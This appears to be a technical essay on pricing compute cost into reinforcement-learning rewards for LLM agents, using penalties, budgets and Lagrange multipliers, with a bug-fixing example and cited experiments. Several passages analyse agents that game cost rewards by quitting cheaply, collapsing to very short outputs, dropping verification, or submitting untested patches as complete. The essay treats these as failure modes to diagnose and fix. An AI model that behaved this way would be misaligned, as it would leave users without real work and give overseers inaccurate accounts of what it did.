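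The deduction also covers only reasoning tokens, so a model could reduce its reasoning and compensate with more tool calls, which add input charges and waiting time. In a separate experiment with teams of agents, DeepSeek penalized time by adding up the durations along the longest chain of dependent steps, using fixed processing rates for tokens and measured running times for tools. Unlike the critical steps in *Kimi K2.5*, this measure distinguishes a one-second command from a long test run. But the reward also included a bonus for delegating and communicating, which encourages the team to use more resources.

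### Other shapes of penalty

The simplest alternative is a fixed coefficient. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.1 × L ÷ L_max from the reward, where L is the response length and L_max is 4,096 tokens. A 1,000-token answer lost about 0.024. They trained three small models with and without the penalty and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The penalty shortened answers by 28% to 43%, and accuracy rose by one to three percentage points. For one model, average length fell from 1,929 tokens to 1,105 while accuracy rose from 77.2% to 80.4%, so most of the text it cut with this coefficient seems to have been unnecessary.

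Many developers apply the cost penalty only to correct answers, so every failure scores 0. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. The penalty depends on the answer's length and its count of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark repeated self-questioning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 53.1% fewer tokens and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, and their 7-billion-parameter model wrote 35.0% fewer and gained 2.7 points. Because the comparison is relative, though, the penalty per token depends on how much the lengths of those correct answers vary.

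Charging only for successes also changes which option is best. If an option costs the same whether it succeeds or fails, Quick scores 0.60 × (1 − 0.50λ), which stays positive until λ reaches 2 instead of 1.2. At λ = 1.5, a repaired bug is worth $0.67. Quick spends $0.50 per attempt to gain an average of $0.40, so the company loses $0.10 on each bug, but the agent scores 0.15 and keeps trying. The thresholds between the other options barely move. Mainly, the agent has too little reason to abandon a bug it probably can't fix, and the models that Bai and colleagues studied already tended to spend most on bugs that none of them fixed.

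Zhang and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in a second version, which lets the user request a short, moderate or long answer. A correct answer loses a flat 0.3 only if it exceeds the requested length. They made wrong answers lose reward for every token, because they wanted the model to stop early on problems beyond its ability. *DLER* (2025) describes an even blunter penalty, close to a per-task cap, which gives no reward to any response past a length limit.

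The price can also vary with the difficulty of the task. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) does this with an Adaptive Length Penalty. The model attempts each problem K times, and the training program multiplies the price per token by the share of attempts that succeed, or by 1/K if that is larger. With 16 attempts, the model is charged the full price on a problem it always solves and a sixteenth of it on one it solves once or never.

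They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for 100 steps and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 51% | 3,309 | 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |

The savings were largest on the easiest test. Across all three tests, the trained model used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times for the original model. Phrases that signal checking, such as "verify", fell by about two thirds. This drop did little harm in these tests, but it would be worrying in an agent that edits software. Xiang and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they compared their model with published models trained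 on different data.

The case for a lower price on hard tasks is less clear. A uniform price already allows long work when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Dividing the price by 16 is equivalent to valuing a success 16 times as much, which makes sense only if solving hard problems is more valuable. The adaptive penalty also sets its lowest price on problems that the model never solves, where extra tokens may achieve nothing. It is probably best justified as a training aid, since it penalizes long attempts less while the model is still learning to solve hard problems.

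### How group normalisation changes the price

GRPO can cancel out the price that a designer writes into the reward, because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all fix the same bug, at costs of $0.50, $1.00, $1.50 and $5.00. The mean cost is $2.00 and the standard deviation is about $1.77.

| Cost of the successful rollout | Advantage with division, at any price | Without division, λ = 0.01 | Without division, λ = 0.5 |
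|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | +0.85 | +0.015 | +0.75 |
| $1.00 | +0.57 | +0.010 | +0.50 |
| $1.50 | +0.28 | +0.005 | +0.25 |
| $5.00 | −1.70 | −0.030 | −1.50 |

All four succeed, so cost alone decides the ranking. With division, the $5.00 repair gets an advantage of −1.70 even if the price is a hundredth of a cent per dollar. In a group where half the rollouts succeed and cost doesn't count, a failure gets only −1. Training therefore discourages this successful repair more strongly than it would an ordinary failure.

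*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this cancellation, and *APR* (2026) points out that adjusting the coefficient may then have little effect. The problem can grow as the agent improves. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone apps, found that groups with equal rewards tended to become more common during training. Such groups provide no training signal without a cost term, but adding even a tiny one makes them produce full-strength updates toward lower cost. The pressure to reduce cost therefore rises as these groups become more common, even though the designer has not changed the coefficient.

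This may explain why the Adaptive Length Penalty worked with a coefficient of only 10⁻⁷. If the coefficient applies per token, a response that filled the 16,384-token training context would lose less than 0.002 of a point, yet average length fell by about half. In another comparison by Xiang and colleagues, reducing the coefficient tenfold lengthened answers by only 9% to 57%, depending on the test.

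Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the general case. When training combines success and cost before dividing, the effective weight on standardised cost is

λ × (standard deviation of cost) ÷ (standard deviation of the combined score)

If every rollout succeeds, this weight is 1 for any λ. When some rollouts in a group succeed and others fail, it depends on how much success and cost vary, and on whether the successful rollouts have higher costs.

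They tested fixed weights in a small simulated world where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and is penalised for stepping on lava. With the combined reward, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava visits close to the minimum, so larger weights could reduce them very little further. Standardising success and each penalty separately before adding them gave more gradual control, and the agent reached its goal more often.

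Fixed weights did badly in their driving experiment. The starting model scored 0.651 out of 1 on recorded road scenes, and training it with four different fixed-weight rewards lowered the score to between 0.445 and 0.623. One of these runs gave a weight of 0.8 to staying on the drivable area and combined the rewards before normalising them. The share of scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area still fell from 79% to 64%, while its progress along the route improved. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because training directly on the official driving score also lowered that score, to 0.612. But normalising each reward separately worked better than normalising the combined reward under both sets of weights. A version that adjusted the weights during training scored 0.774.

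When the cost is money, separate standardisation has the drawback of giving a dollar a different weight in different groups, as the rescaling in *ToolOrchestra* does. A designer who wants λ to mean a fixed amount of reward per dollar should subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Lamb and colleagues do.

Subtracting the mean can still give a success a negative advantage. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three correct answers out of six score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty, and the wrong ones score 0. The mean is 0.255, so the advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17. If the penalty reflects the real value of success and cost, the negative advantage is intended, because the answer was worth less than an average attempt. If the coefficient was a guess, training may discourage good answers for no reason. *Tackling Length Inflation Without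 Trade-offs* (2026) suggests a short calibration run that tries several coefficients and checks how often a top-scoring answer of average length keeps a non-negative advantage.

### Giving up cheaply

A good penalty should teach an agent to abandon hopeless bugs, which saves money, but training can also teach it to abandon bugs that it could learn to fix. Wei and colleagues note that when every rollout in a group fails, the advantages depend only on length. Suppose four failures cost $0.20, $2, $4 and $6, and the agent in the $0.20 rollout read the bug report and stopped. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.31, +0.48, −0.44 and −1.36. The rollout that stopped at once therefore gets a larger advantage than a success does in an ordinary group where half the rollouts succeed.

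Four failures are weak evidence that a bug is hopeless. If the agent can fix it 20% of the time, all four attempts will still fail in 41% of groups. Each of those groups pushes the agent towards quitting, which makes future successes rarer.

The filter that Golubev and colleagues use to drop groups with equal rewards would not catch these groups, because the cost term makes the rewards differ. A designer could instead test for equal task rewards before subtracting cost. Leaving out the division also helps, because at λ = 0.01 the immediate failure would then have an advantage of only about +0.03. Subtracting cost only from successes removes the incentive to fail quickly, but the agent again has no reason to stop when it is failing.

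The agent may be quitting too soon if its cost drops mostly on hard tasks and it submits more empty or untested patches. Average success may hardly change at first if most tasks are easy, so the developer should track success and cost separately by difficulty. The developer can also run the model from before the penalty on tasks that the agent now abandons early. If the older model solves a fair share of them, the agent has learned to quit too soon.

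### Collapse to very short outputs

In a more severe failure, the model shortens its work on every problem until it can no longer solve problems it used to solve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 1,200 steps. They rewarded brevity in correct answers with a weight of 0.3 and varied the weight on the length of wrong answers. The original model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

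| Training step | Wrong-answer weight 0.01 | Weight 0, first run | Weight 0, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 89.2%, 4,666 tokens | 86.2%, 5,142 tokens | 87.8%, 4,753 tokens |
| 400 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens |
| 600 | 76.0%, 1,598 tokens | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens |
| 1,200 | 65.8%, 901 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |

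At step 400, the run with a weight of 0.01 used little more than half the original tokens, with almost the same accuracy. By step 600, it had lost nearly 12 points of accuracy. Short training runs are therefore poor evidence that a penalty is safe. The rapid drop in length was an early warning, since the run whose accuracy held up was still using 4,678 tokens at step 400.

Lee and colleagues blame the length penalty applied to wrong answers. In mixed groups, this penalty slightly but steadily favours shorter answers, and in groups where every answer is wrong, normalisation magnifies it. When the lengths in those all-wrong groups are nearly equal, each token of difference has a larger effect, so a gap of one token can matter as much as a gap of a thousand. Lee and colleagues describe the advantages themselves as growing without limit in this case, which isn't quite right, because two answers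 of different lengths always get advantages of +1 and −1.

The evidence against applying the penalty to wrong answers is weaker than they suggest. All three positive weights led to collapse, but so did one of the two runs with a weight of zero. One of their printed reward formulas also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of what their analysis assumes, so it is unclear what the experiment penalised. Zhang and colleagues applied a penalty to right and wrong answers alike and reported no collapse, and DeepSeek's penalty also applies to both.

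Girgis and colleagues saw a milder version of this in grade-school mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with fixed weights averaged 127 tokens and solved 76.8% of problems. When training instead enforced a target for correctness, the model averaged 257 tokens and solved 88.7%. The fixed-weight method already standardised each reward separately, so standardising alone doesn't prevent a model from shortening its output too much.

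The training system can also bias a model toward short responses. When many rollouts run at once, the short ones finish first and fill the early training batches. DeepSeek sometimes discards these early rollouts so that the model doesn't overfit to short responses. A developer who sees lengths fall should therefore compare with a run at λ = 0 before attributing the change to the penalty.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to penalize length only in correct answers, measure it against a running average of recent correct answers, and weaken the incentive for brevity whenever accuracy drops. On MATH-500, this cut tokens by 62% with accuracy close to the original model's. However, the designer no longer sets a fixed trade-off between success and cost, because it changes with accuracy during training.

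## Writing cost as a constraint and choosing what the budget limits

Users can't tell from a penalty how much a task will cost. A budget gives them a figure, such as "$2.00 per bug", but the meaning of that figure depends on what the designer chooses to limit.

| Kind of budget | Formula | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget | E[C] ≤ B | Over many tasks, the bill comes to no more than about B per task |
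| Per-task cap | C ≤ B in every rollout | No task costs more than B |
| Overspend-rate limit | P(C > B) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of tasks cost more than B |

P(C > B) is the probability that a rollout costs more than B, and δ is the highest such probability that the designer will accept. If δ is zero, the overspend-rate limit is the same as a per-task cap.

An average budget suits whoever pays the total bill. A company that sends the agent 10,000 bugs a month under an average budget of $2.00 can expect to pay at most about $20,000, provided the bugs are no harder than the ones used to measure the average. An average budget doesn't limit the cost of any single bug, so someone paying for just one would want a cap. An overspend-rate limit suits a service that quotes a price and can cover a few overruns itself.

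### Three budgets of $2.00 for the bug-fixing agent

Assume for now that each of the bug-fixing agent's options always costs exactly its average. Under an average budget of $2.00, the agent can't afford Thorough on every bug, but it can use Thorough on a share q of them and Standard on the rest:

4.00q + 1.50(1 − q) = 2.00, so q = 0.2

If the agent uses Thorough on 20% of bugs and Standard on the other 80%, it fixes 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82% of bugs. A per-task cap of $2.00 rules out Thorough, so the agent uses Standard every time. If the agent may exceed $2.00 on up to 10% of bugs, it uses Thorough on 10% and Standard on the rest.

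| Budget | Best policy | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 on average | Thorough on 20%, Standard on 80% | 82% | $2.00 |
| $2.00 cap on every bug | Standard on all | 80% | $1.50 |
| At most 10% of bugs over $2.00 | Thorough on 10%, Standard on 90% | 81% | $1.75 |

The cap leaves $0.50 per bug unspent because savings on one bug can't pay for extra work on another. Under the average budget, the agent spends that money and fixes two more bugs in every hundred, at $25 per additional bug. An agent that could tell which bugs needed Thorough would fix more than two additional bugs per hundred.

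Real costs vary from one attempt to the next, which matters much more when the budget caps each attempt than when it limits the average. Suppose Standard costs $1.00 on 80% of bugs and $3.50 on the other 20%. Its average is still $1.50, but a $2.00 cap now stops one attempt in five. If the expensive attempts succeed as often as the cheap ones, the success rate falls from 80% to 64%, barely above Quick's 60%. A designer should therefore choose a cap based on the full distribution of costs, because the average is a poor guide to how many attempts the cap will stop.

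### How averages and pooled limits hide overruns

An agent can meet an average budget and still overspend on nearly every task. With a budget of $2.00 per bug, 99 bugs could cost $2.01 each and one could cost $1.00, for an average just under $2.00. Markov's inequality limits how common large overruns can be. Since costs can't be negative, at most half of the bugs can cost $4.00 or more, and at most a tenth can cost $20 or more. This is a weak assurance for someone who expected to pay $2.00 per bug.

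An overspend-rate limit controls how often overruns happen but not how large they are. A rollout that passes $2.00 counts as one overrun, even if it goes on to spend another $400. A designer can add a second, higher cap, such as $10 on every bug. One of the reward schemes Lamb and colleagues test instead combines a penalty for any overspending with another that grows with the amount.

When users set their own budgets, a limit on the average cost across all users can also let the agent exceed some of those budgets. Suppose half the users allow $1.00 per bug, half allow $10.00, and the designer requires only that the average cost stay below $5.50. The agent can meet this requirement by using Thorough for everyone at $4.00, but the users who allowed $1.00 then pay four times what they agreed to. If the agent had kept to a $1.00 average for those users, it would have mixed Quick and Standard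 equally and fixed 70% of their bugs instead of 90%.

Pooling has the same effect on an overspend-rate limit. An agent with an overall limit of 10% can overspend on 20% of the tight budgets and none of the generous ones. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate limit for each budget b that they use in training:

P(C > b, given that the budget is b) ≤ δ, for every b

With separate limits for each budget, compliance at one budget can no longer offset overruns at another, but overruns can still be concentrated on certain tasks. A team that sends the agent only difficult bugs may see an overrun rate far above δ, because the limit applies to the average over easy and difficult bugs with the same budget. If difficulty is known in advance, the designer could also set separate limits by difficulty, but would need enough rollouts in each category to measure the rate.

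### Putting a per-task cap into the reward

Training can enforce a per-task cap by stopping the rollout at the limit, or by letting it continue and changing its reward. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, a study of agents that pay for each tool call, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the second kind of reward as

reward = J × (1 if total cost ≤ B, otherwise 0)

where J is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the answer. A perfect answer that costs one cent too much earns nothing. A harsher version gives −1 to any rollout that overspends.

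The earlier example of four attempts at one bug shows how the rules differ under a $2.00 cap. The last two columns give each attempt's advantage, computed as its reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Reward with a cutoff | Reward with zero for overspending | Reward with −1 for overspending | Advantage, zero rule | Advantage, −1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
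| Success at $0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Success at $50 | 0, stopped at $2 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Failure at $2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Failure at $6 | 0, stopped at $2 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The cutoff and the zero rule give the same rewards here, but they train the agent on different text. The cutoff ends the rollout at $2.00, so training can't discourage anything the agent would have done after that. With the zero rule, the actions that took the agent from $2.00 to $50 are part of the rollout and become less likely. The cutoff is much cheaper to run, since these four attempts would cost at most $6.50 instead of $58.50. However, it keeps every rollout within budget, so, as Lamb and colleagues point out, staying within budget during training is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself. In their experiments, the zero rule generally led to more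 success within budget than the cutoff.

The −1 rule reinforces the $2 failure only because it stayed within budget. It also changes when an agent should take a risk. Suppose the agent has $0.50 left, and one more idea has a 30% chance of fixing the bug within budget, a 40% chance of running over, and a 30% chance of failing within budget. Under the zero rule, trying the idea is worth 0.30 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the agent should try. Under the −1 rule, trying is worth 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so it should stop. That caution makes sense if an overrun does real damage, such as emptying a prepaid account that other work depends on. If the cap is only a rough preference, the −1 rule seems badly wrong, because it ranks an empty patch above a working fix that cost $2.01.

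Gentler rules reduce the reward in proportion to the overrun. One that Lamb and colleagues adapt from a penalty on overlong mathematical answers deducts

0.5 × (C ÷ B − 1), up to a maximum of 0.5

from any rollout that exceeds its budget. With a $2.00 budget, a fix that costs $3.00 scores 0.75, and one that costs $4.00 or more scores 0.5. This keeps expensive successes useful as examples, which helps when the agent rarely succeeds within budget. But it is really a price that applies only above B. An agent with a hard bug and an exhausted budget will often do better by carrying on than by stopping. The price also depends on the budget, since overspending by $1.00 loses 0.5 on a $1.00 budget and 0.05 on a $10.00 one.

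### Budget training in Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the developers estimate a token budget for each training problem. On a simple task with a checkable answer, a correct response within the budget gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and any response over the budget gets −1. Agentic tasks and tasks without checkable answers use different rewards.

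The developers first train a maximum-effort model with a fairly large budget, then lower the budget to train high-effort and low-effort versions. They do this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which produces nine specialist models. They then combine the nine by on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities the appropriate specialist gives to each token. *ORBIT* (2026) also trains separate behaviour for each effort level before distilling it into one model.

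Users of Kimi K3 never see the token budgets. Kimi's developer documentation, *Reasoning Effort*, lists three settings, low, high and max, with max as the default. Although training uses a per-task cap, users get no guarantee of what a task will cost. DeepSeek's effort control comes from a penalty and gives no such guarantee either, so the choice between a penalty and a constraint in training need not determine what a user gets.

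The earlier Kimi K2.5 project used token budgets to make a model more concise in general. *Kimi K2.5* reports that models trained under rigid budgets often failed to benefit from more tokens later, and kept cutting their reasoning short on hard problems. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two phases, switching after a fixed number of training iterations. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer that exceeds the problem's budget earns 0. In the other phase, every correct answer earns its full reward up to the model's maximum length.

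The budget comes from the lengths of the model's own correct answers, measured once at the start. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, and its six correct answers use 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens. A budget at the 50th percentile is 4,500 tokens, so the three longest correct answers earn no reward in a budgeted phase, but they earn full reward again in the next phase. The budget applies only while the average score on that problem is above a threshold. If shortening the answers causes too many mistakes, the limit is removed until the score recovers.

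When the developers tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, the model used 25–30% fewer tokens with almost no loss of performance. It repeated fewer checks and mechanical calculations. Although the training covered only mathematics and programming, the model's answers on tests of science and general knowledge also became shorter. But Toggle doesn't teach the model to keep to a budget that a user sets. As Raschka notes, both phases train the same model, and users can't switch between them.

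### Tightening the budget during training

A tight cap can prevent an agent from learning at all. If 1% of its rollouts succeed within budget, then 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no such success. Under the zero rule, the agent learns nothing from those groups, even if it could learn a method that fits the budget.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) proposes starting with a loose budget and tightening it as the agent improves. For each task, the training program samples several rollouts without enforcing the final budget. It then finds the budget closest to the final one at which the agent still succeeds often enough to learn.

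Suppose the final cap is $1.00 and the agent makes ten attempts at a bug. Six succeed, at $1.50, $2.00, $2.50, $3.00, $4.00 and $6.00. If the designer wants at least 30% of attempts to earn a reward, the budget for this bug is $2.50, because three of the ten attempts succeed within it. Training reinforces those three, and if the agent gets cheaper as a result, the next budget will be lower. If the agent succeeds on fewer than 30% of attempts even with no limit, the program uses its actual success rate as the target instead. If the agent never succeeds, no budget will earn it a reward.

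Tzannetos and colleagues show mathematically that this speeds up learning in a simple search through a binary tree, and they tested it on navigation and on mathematics with language models. One example asks for the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount. The original model explained its answer in sentences. After 400,000 training episodes, its working was just "100*.7=70". The answer was still right, and a calculation that short is easy to check. In a software agent, similar compression could remove the explanation that a programmer needs to review a patch.

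This method trains the model for one final budget and doesn't tell it what that budget is. That works if every user has the same limit. The Kimi K3 specialists also start with a generous budget that becomes tighter, but the developers keep a model from each stage, so the low-effort training can't erase what the maximum-effort version learned. Lamb and colleagues train a single agent on several budgets at once and state the budget in each request, which also works for budgets between those used in training.

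### Why the agent must see its remaining budget

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has written a plausible patch, and a full test run would cost $0.60. The agent should run the tests if it has $1.50 left, but submit the patch without running them if it has only $0.30. If it can't tell these situations apart, it has to run the tests with the same probability in both, and one of the two users will get the wrong decision.

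The remaining budget therefore has to be an input to the policy. In place of π(a | h), the agent uses

π(a | h, b, B)

where B is the total budget and b is what remains. After each action, the surrounding software subtracts the cost of that action from b and writes the new figure into the next message. An agent could in principle work out b from its history, but it would have to count its own tokens exactly and know the price of each call, including any discount for cached input. It is much easier for the software to do the subtraction.

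An agent that can see its budget may still manage it poorly. Lamb and colleagues tested agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates by writing Python code, and told every agent its total and remaining budget at each turn. With 36 turns available, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within budget, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model completed 19%.

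Three of the agents trained with budget-dependent rewards made more app calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with 10 turns compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn whatever its budget, even though its instructions also recommended combining calls. These averages cover only rollouts that finished within budget. The experiments don't include an agent trained without budget messages, so they can't show how much the messages contributed on their own.

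Liu and colleagues found similar problems when the budget was in money. They added prices to a set of tool-use tasks and reported the remaining budget after every call. Strong models often overspent by retrying calls and exploring without success. More advanced reasoning models kept to the budget more often, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

One example is an analyst who has an agent research hundreds of stocks every day, with a spending cap on each. Web searches cost almost nothing but often need repeating. Searches of official filings cost more, and their results depend on how the agent words its query. A premium data service is accurate, but one call can use up most of the cap. An agent that buys the premium data too early may have nothing left for the rest of the question, even if the purchase looked reasonable at the time.

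Liu and colleagues deal with this by checking each call before the agent makes it. A second model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming that every call returns what the agent wants, and estimates the probability that each call actually will. The program divides each price by that probability to allow for retries. A $0.40 search with a 50% chance of success counts as $0.80, and a $0.90 data purchase with a 90% chance counts as $1.00. The projected total is $1.80, so if the agent has $1.50 left, the program blocks the search and shows the agent the plan that would have overspent. The designer can multiply the projection by a factor below 1 to allow more risk, but the program always blocks a call that costs more than the remaining budget.

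They prefer this to reinforcement learning because tools and prices change after training, and practising with paid tools is expensive. The AppWorld results weaken that argument only a little, because those budgets counted turns, calls and tokens, none of which change in price. *ToolOrchestra* weakens it more by using varied price lists, though these don't cover a tool that becomes less reliable after training. The two approaches are compatible, since a trained agent can plan within its budget and a separate check can catch the plans that still go wrong.

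None of the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained complied perfectly with its budget, so a strict budget still needs a cutoff when people use the agent. To make that cutoff less wasteful, the designer can have the agent reserve enough money to submit its result. Raschka describes how the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model, prepared it for interruptions by cutting reasoning off at random points in the training examples and keeping the original final answers, so that the model practised answering from incomplete reasoning. A coding agent could similarly save its best patch so far and submit it when the money runs out. This could rescue a fair number of tasks, since about a quarter of the unfinished rollouts in *SWE-Master* already contained a working fix.

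### Minimising cost for a required reliability

Some customers know how reliable the agent has to be and want to pay as little as possible for it. The designer can then reverse the constraint:

minimise E[C] subject to E[R] ≥ r

where r is the required success rate. If the bug-fixing agent has to fix 85% of bugs, its cheapest policy uses Standard on half of them and Thorough on the other half, at an average of $2.75. A requirement of 82% brings back the mixture that the $2.00 average budget produced.

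Si, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, train a coordinating model to reach a user-set reliability at the lowest cost. It runs other models and tools in sequence, choosing among models with different costs and accuracies. The training adjusts both the policy, which produces a score, and a threshold for that score.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to set how high a score must be. In the basic version, if the user asks for 90% reliability, the method sets a threshold that would have met the requirement on about 90% of the known cases. The same rate holds on average for new cases, as long as they come from the same source. Si and colleagues use an online version, which adjusts the threshold as new results arrive. On two sets of questions that require combining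 several facts, their system cost up to 30% less than other cost-aware methods without losing reliability.

Such a guarantee has the same weakness as an average budget. An agent that fixes 95% of easy bugs and 45% of hard ones meets an 85% requirement if four bugs in five are easy. The guarantee also doesn't limit spending, so a batch of unusually difficult bugs could become very expensive. A customer who needs protection against that can add a spending cap, but there may then be no policy that meets both the requirement and the cap.

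### When the budget is too small

With a per-task cap of $0.30, the bug-fixing agent can't afford even Quick, so it has to skip every bug. If the $0.30 is instead an average across bugs, the agent can use Quick on 60% of them and skip the rest, which fixes 36% of all bugs.

In both cases the agent can keep to the budget by doing nothing. A budget is infeasible in the strict sense when no policy can satisfy it. This happens if merely reading the bug report costs $0.05 and the cap is $0.02, or if the customer requires 95% reliability and the best option succeeds 90% of the time.

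These problems look different in the training logs. If the agent nearly always stays within its budget but almost never succeeds, it has probably learned to quit because the cap is too low for a real attempt. If it keeps exceeding the budget however large the penalty gets, the cap may be below the cost of the shortest possible rollout. A Lagrange multiplier would then keep rising without bringing the cost down. Under the zero rule, both kinds of budget can also make the rewards within every group equal, so the agent stops changing.

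To find out whether a cap is achievable, a designer can run the agent many times without one and record the cheapest success on each task. If the cheapest of 30 successes costs $3.00, a $1.00 cap is out of reach for the present agent. A better-trained agent might meet it, so tightening the cap gradually during training is worth trying before giving up on the budget. If progress stops at $2.50, that is a reasonable estimate of the smallest workable cap.

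When a user sets a budget that is too small, the agent should say so early, report what it has found and estimate how much more it needs. It shouldn't spend the whole budget on an attempt it expects to fail, or submit an untested patch as though the work were complete. The zero rule gives the agent no incentive to report the problem early, because stopping at $0.05 with a clear explanation earns 0, the same as failing after spending $2.00.

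A small penalty on spending within the budget would favour stopping early. Another option is to give some credit for correctly reporting that the budget is too small. With a credit of 0.1, the agent does best to stop whenever its chance of success within budget is below 10%. The agent must get this credit only when there is evidence that the report is right, such as many earlier attempts at the same task that found no fix within that budget. Otherwise it could earn credit for giving up on bugs that it could learn to fix.

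The user may then decide to pay more, and the agent has to be able to continue from where it stopped. Lamb and colleagues fix the budget at the start of every rollout and leave budgets that change during a rollout to future work. An agent trained only this way has never practised resuming a task after its budget is raised, so a designer who wants to offer this option should include budget increases in training.

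## Training to a budget with a Lagrange multiplier

An average budget limits the agent's average cost over many tasks, but training still needs a score for each rollout. With a Lagrange multiplier, the training program subtracts the rollout's cost times the multiplier from its reward, as in the penalty formulation, and adjusts the multiplier during training until the average cost fits the budget.

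### Turning a budget into a price

The designer wants to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ B. The Lagrangian puts both parts into one expression:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − B), with λ ≥ 0

The bracket is the average overspend. The problem can be treated as a game in which a trainer picks the policy π to maximise L, and an accountant then picks the multiplier λ to minimise it. If the policy overspends, the accountant can raise λ without limit and drive L towards minus infinity. If the policy stays below the budget, the bracket is negative, so the accountant does best with λ = 0, and L is the average task reward. Among policies that keep to the budget, the trainer should therefore pick the one with the highest average task reward, which solves the original problem.

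Training approximates this game by alternating two steps:

1. Improve the policy at the current price. While λ is fixed, λB is a constant, so maximising L is the same as maximising E[R − λC]. This is ordinary training with a penalty.
2. Adjust the price. L changes with λ at a rate of −(E[C] − B), so the program lowers L by moving λ in the direction of the overspend:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost in the latest batch − B))

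The multiplier rises when the agent goes over budget and falls when it stays under, and the step size η sets how fast it changes. It can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for waste.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has an average budget of $2.00, the multiplier starts at 0 and η is 0.012. Suppose also that the agent immediately switches to the best option for each value of the multiplier, which is Thorough below 0.04 and Standard above it.

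| Update | Price | Option | Average cost | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Thorough | $4.00 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.024 | Thorough | $4.00 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.048 | Standard | $1.50 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.042 | Standard | $1.50 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.036 | Thorough | $4.00 | 0.060 |
| 6–9 | 0.060 falling to 0.042 | Standard | $1.50 | 0.036 |

The pattern then repeats, with one Thorough update for every four Standard ones. Averaged over the cycle, the agent spends $2.00 per bug and fixes 82% of bugs, which matches the best policy for this budget. However, the developer can deploy only one version of the model, which will spend either $4.00 or $1.50 per bug depending on when training stops. A real model changes more gradually and can learn to treat easy and hard bugs differently, but its spending can swing in the same way.

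In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), Tessler and colleagues presented an early form of this method. The multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so the policy has nearly adapted to each value before the next. They prove that training settles on a policy that meets the limit if the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and training can't get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit and whose cost no small change would reduce. They don't prove that the resulting policy is the best one within the limit. The method also works whatever the scale of the task reward. If a designer doubled every reward, the multiplier would settle at twice its former value.

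They tested it on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 suited the four-legged Ant, whose reward fell only from 1,313 to 1,012, but it reduced HalfCheetah's reward from 2,990 to about zero. When the weight was adjusted during training, HalfCheetah earned 1,547 and used 26.7% torque. Two other robots also slightly exceeded the limit.

The method did badly on the Walker2d robot. Without any penalty, the robot earned a reward of 3,364 at 24.6% torque, which already met the limit. With the adjusted penalty weight, it earned only 592, at 25.2% torque. The fixed weights in the comparison were also far apart (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100), so a finer search might have found better ones.

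### A clipped cost and a ceiling on the price

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, adapt the method to language models that solve mathematics problems under an average token budget. For a response of L tokens, they define

overrun = max(0, L − B) ÷ B

training reward = R − λ × overrun

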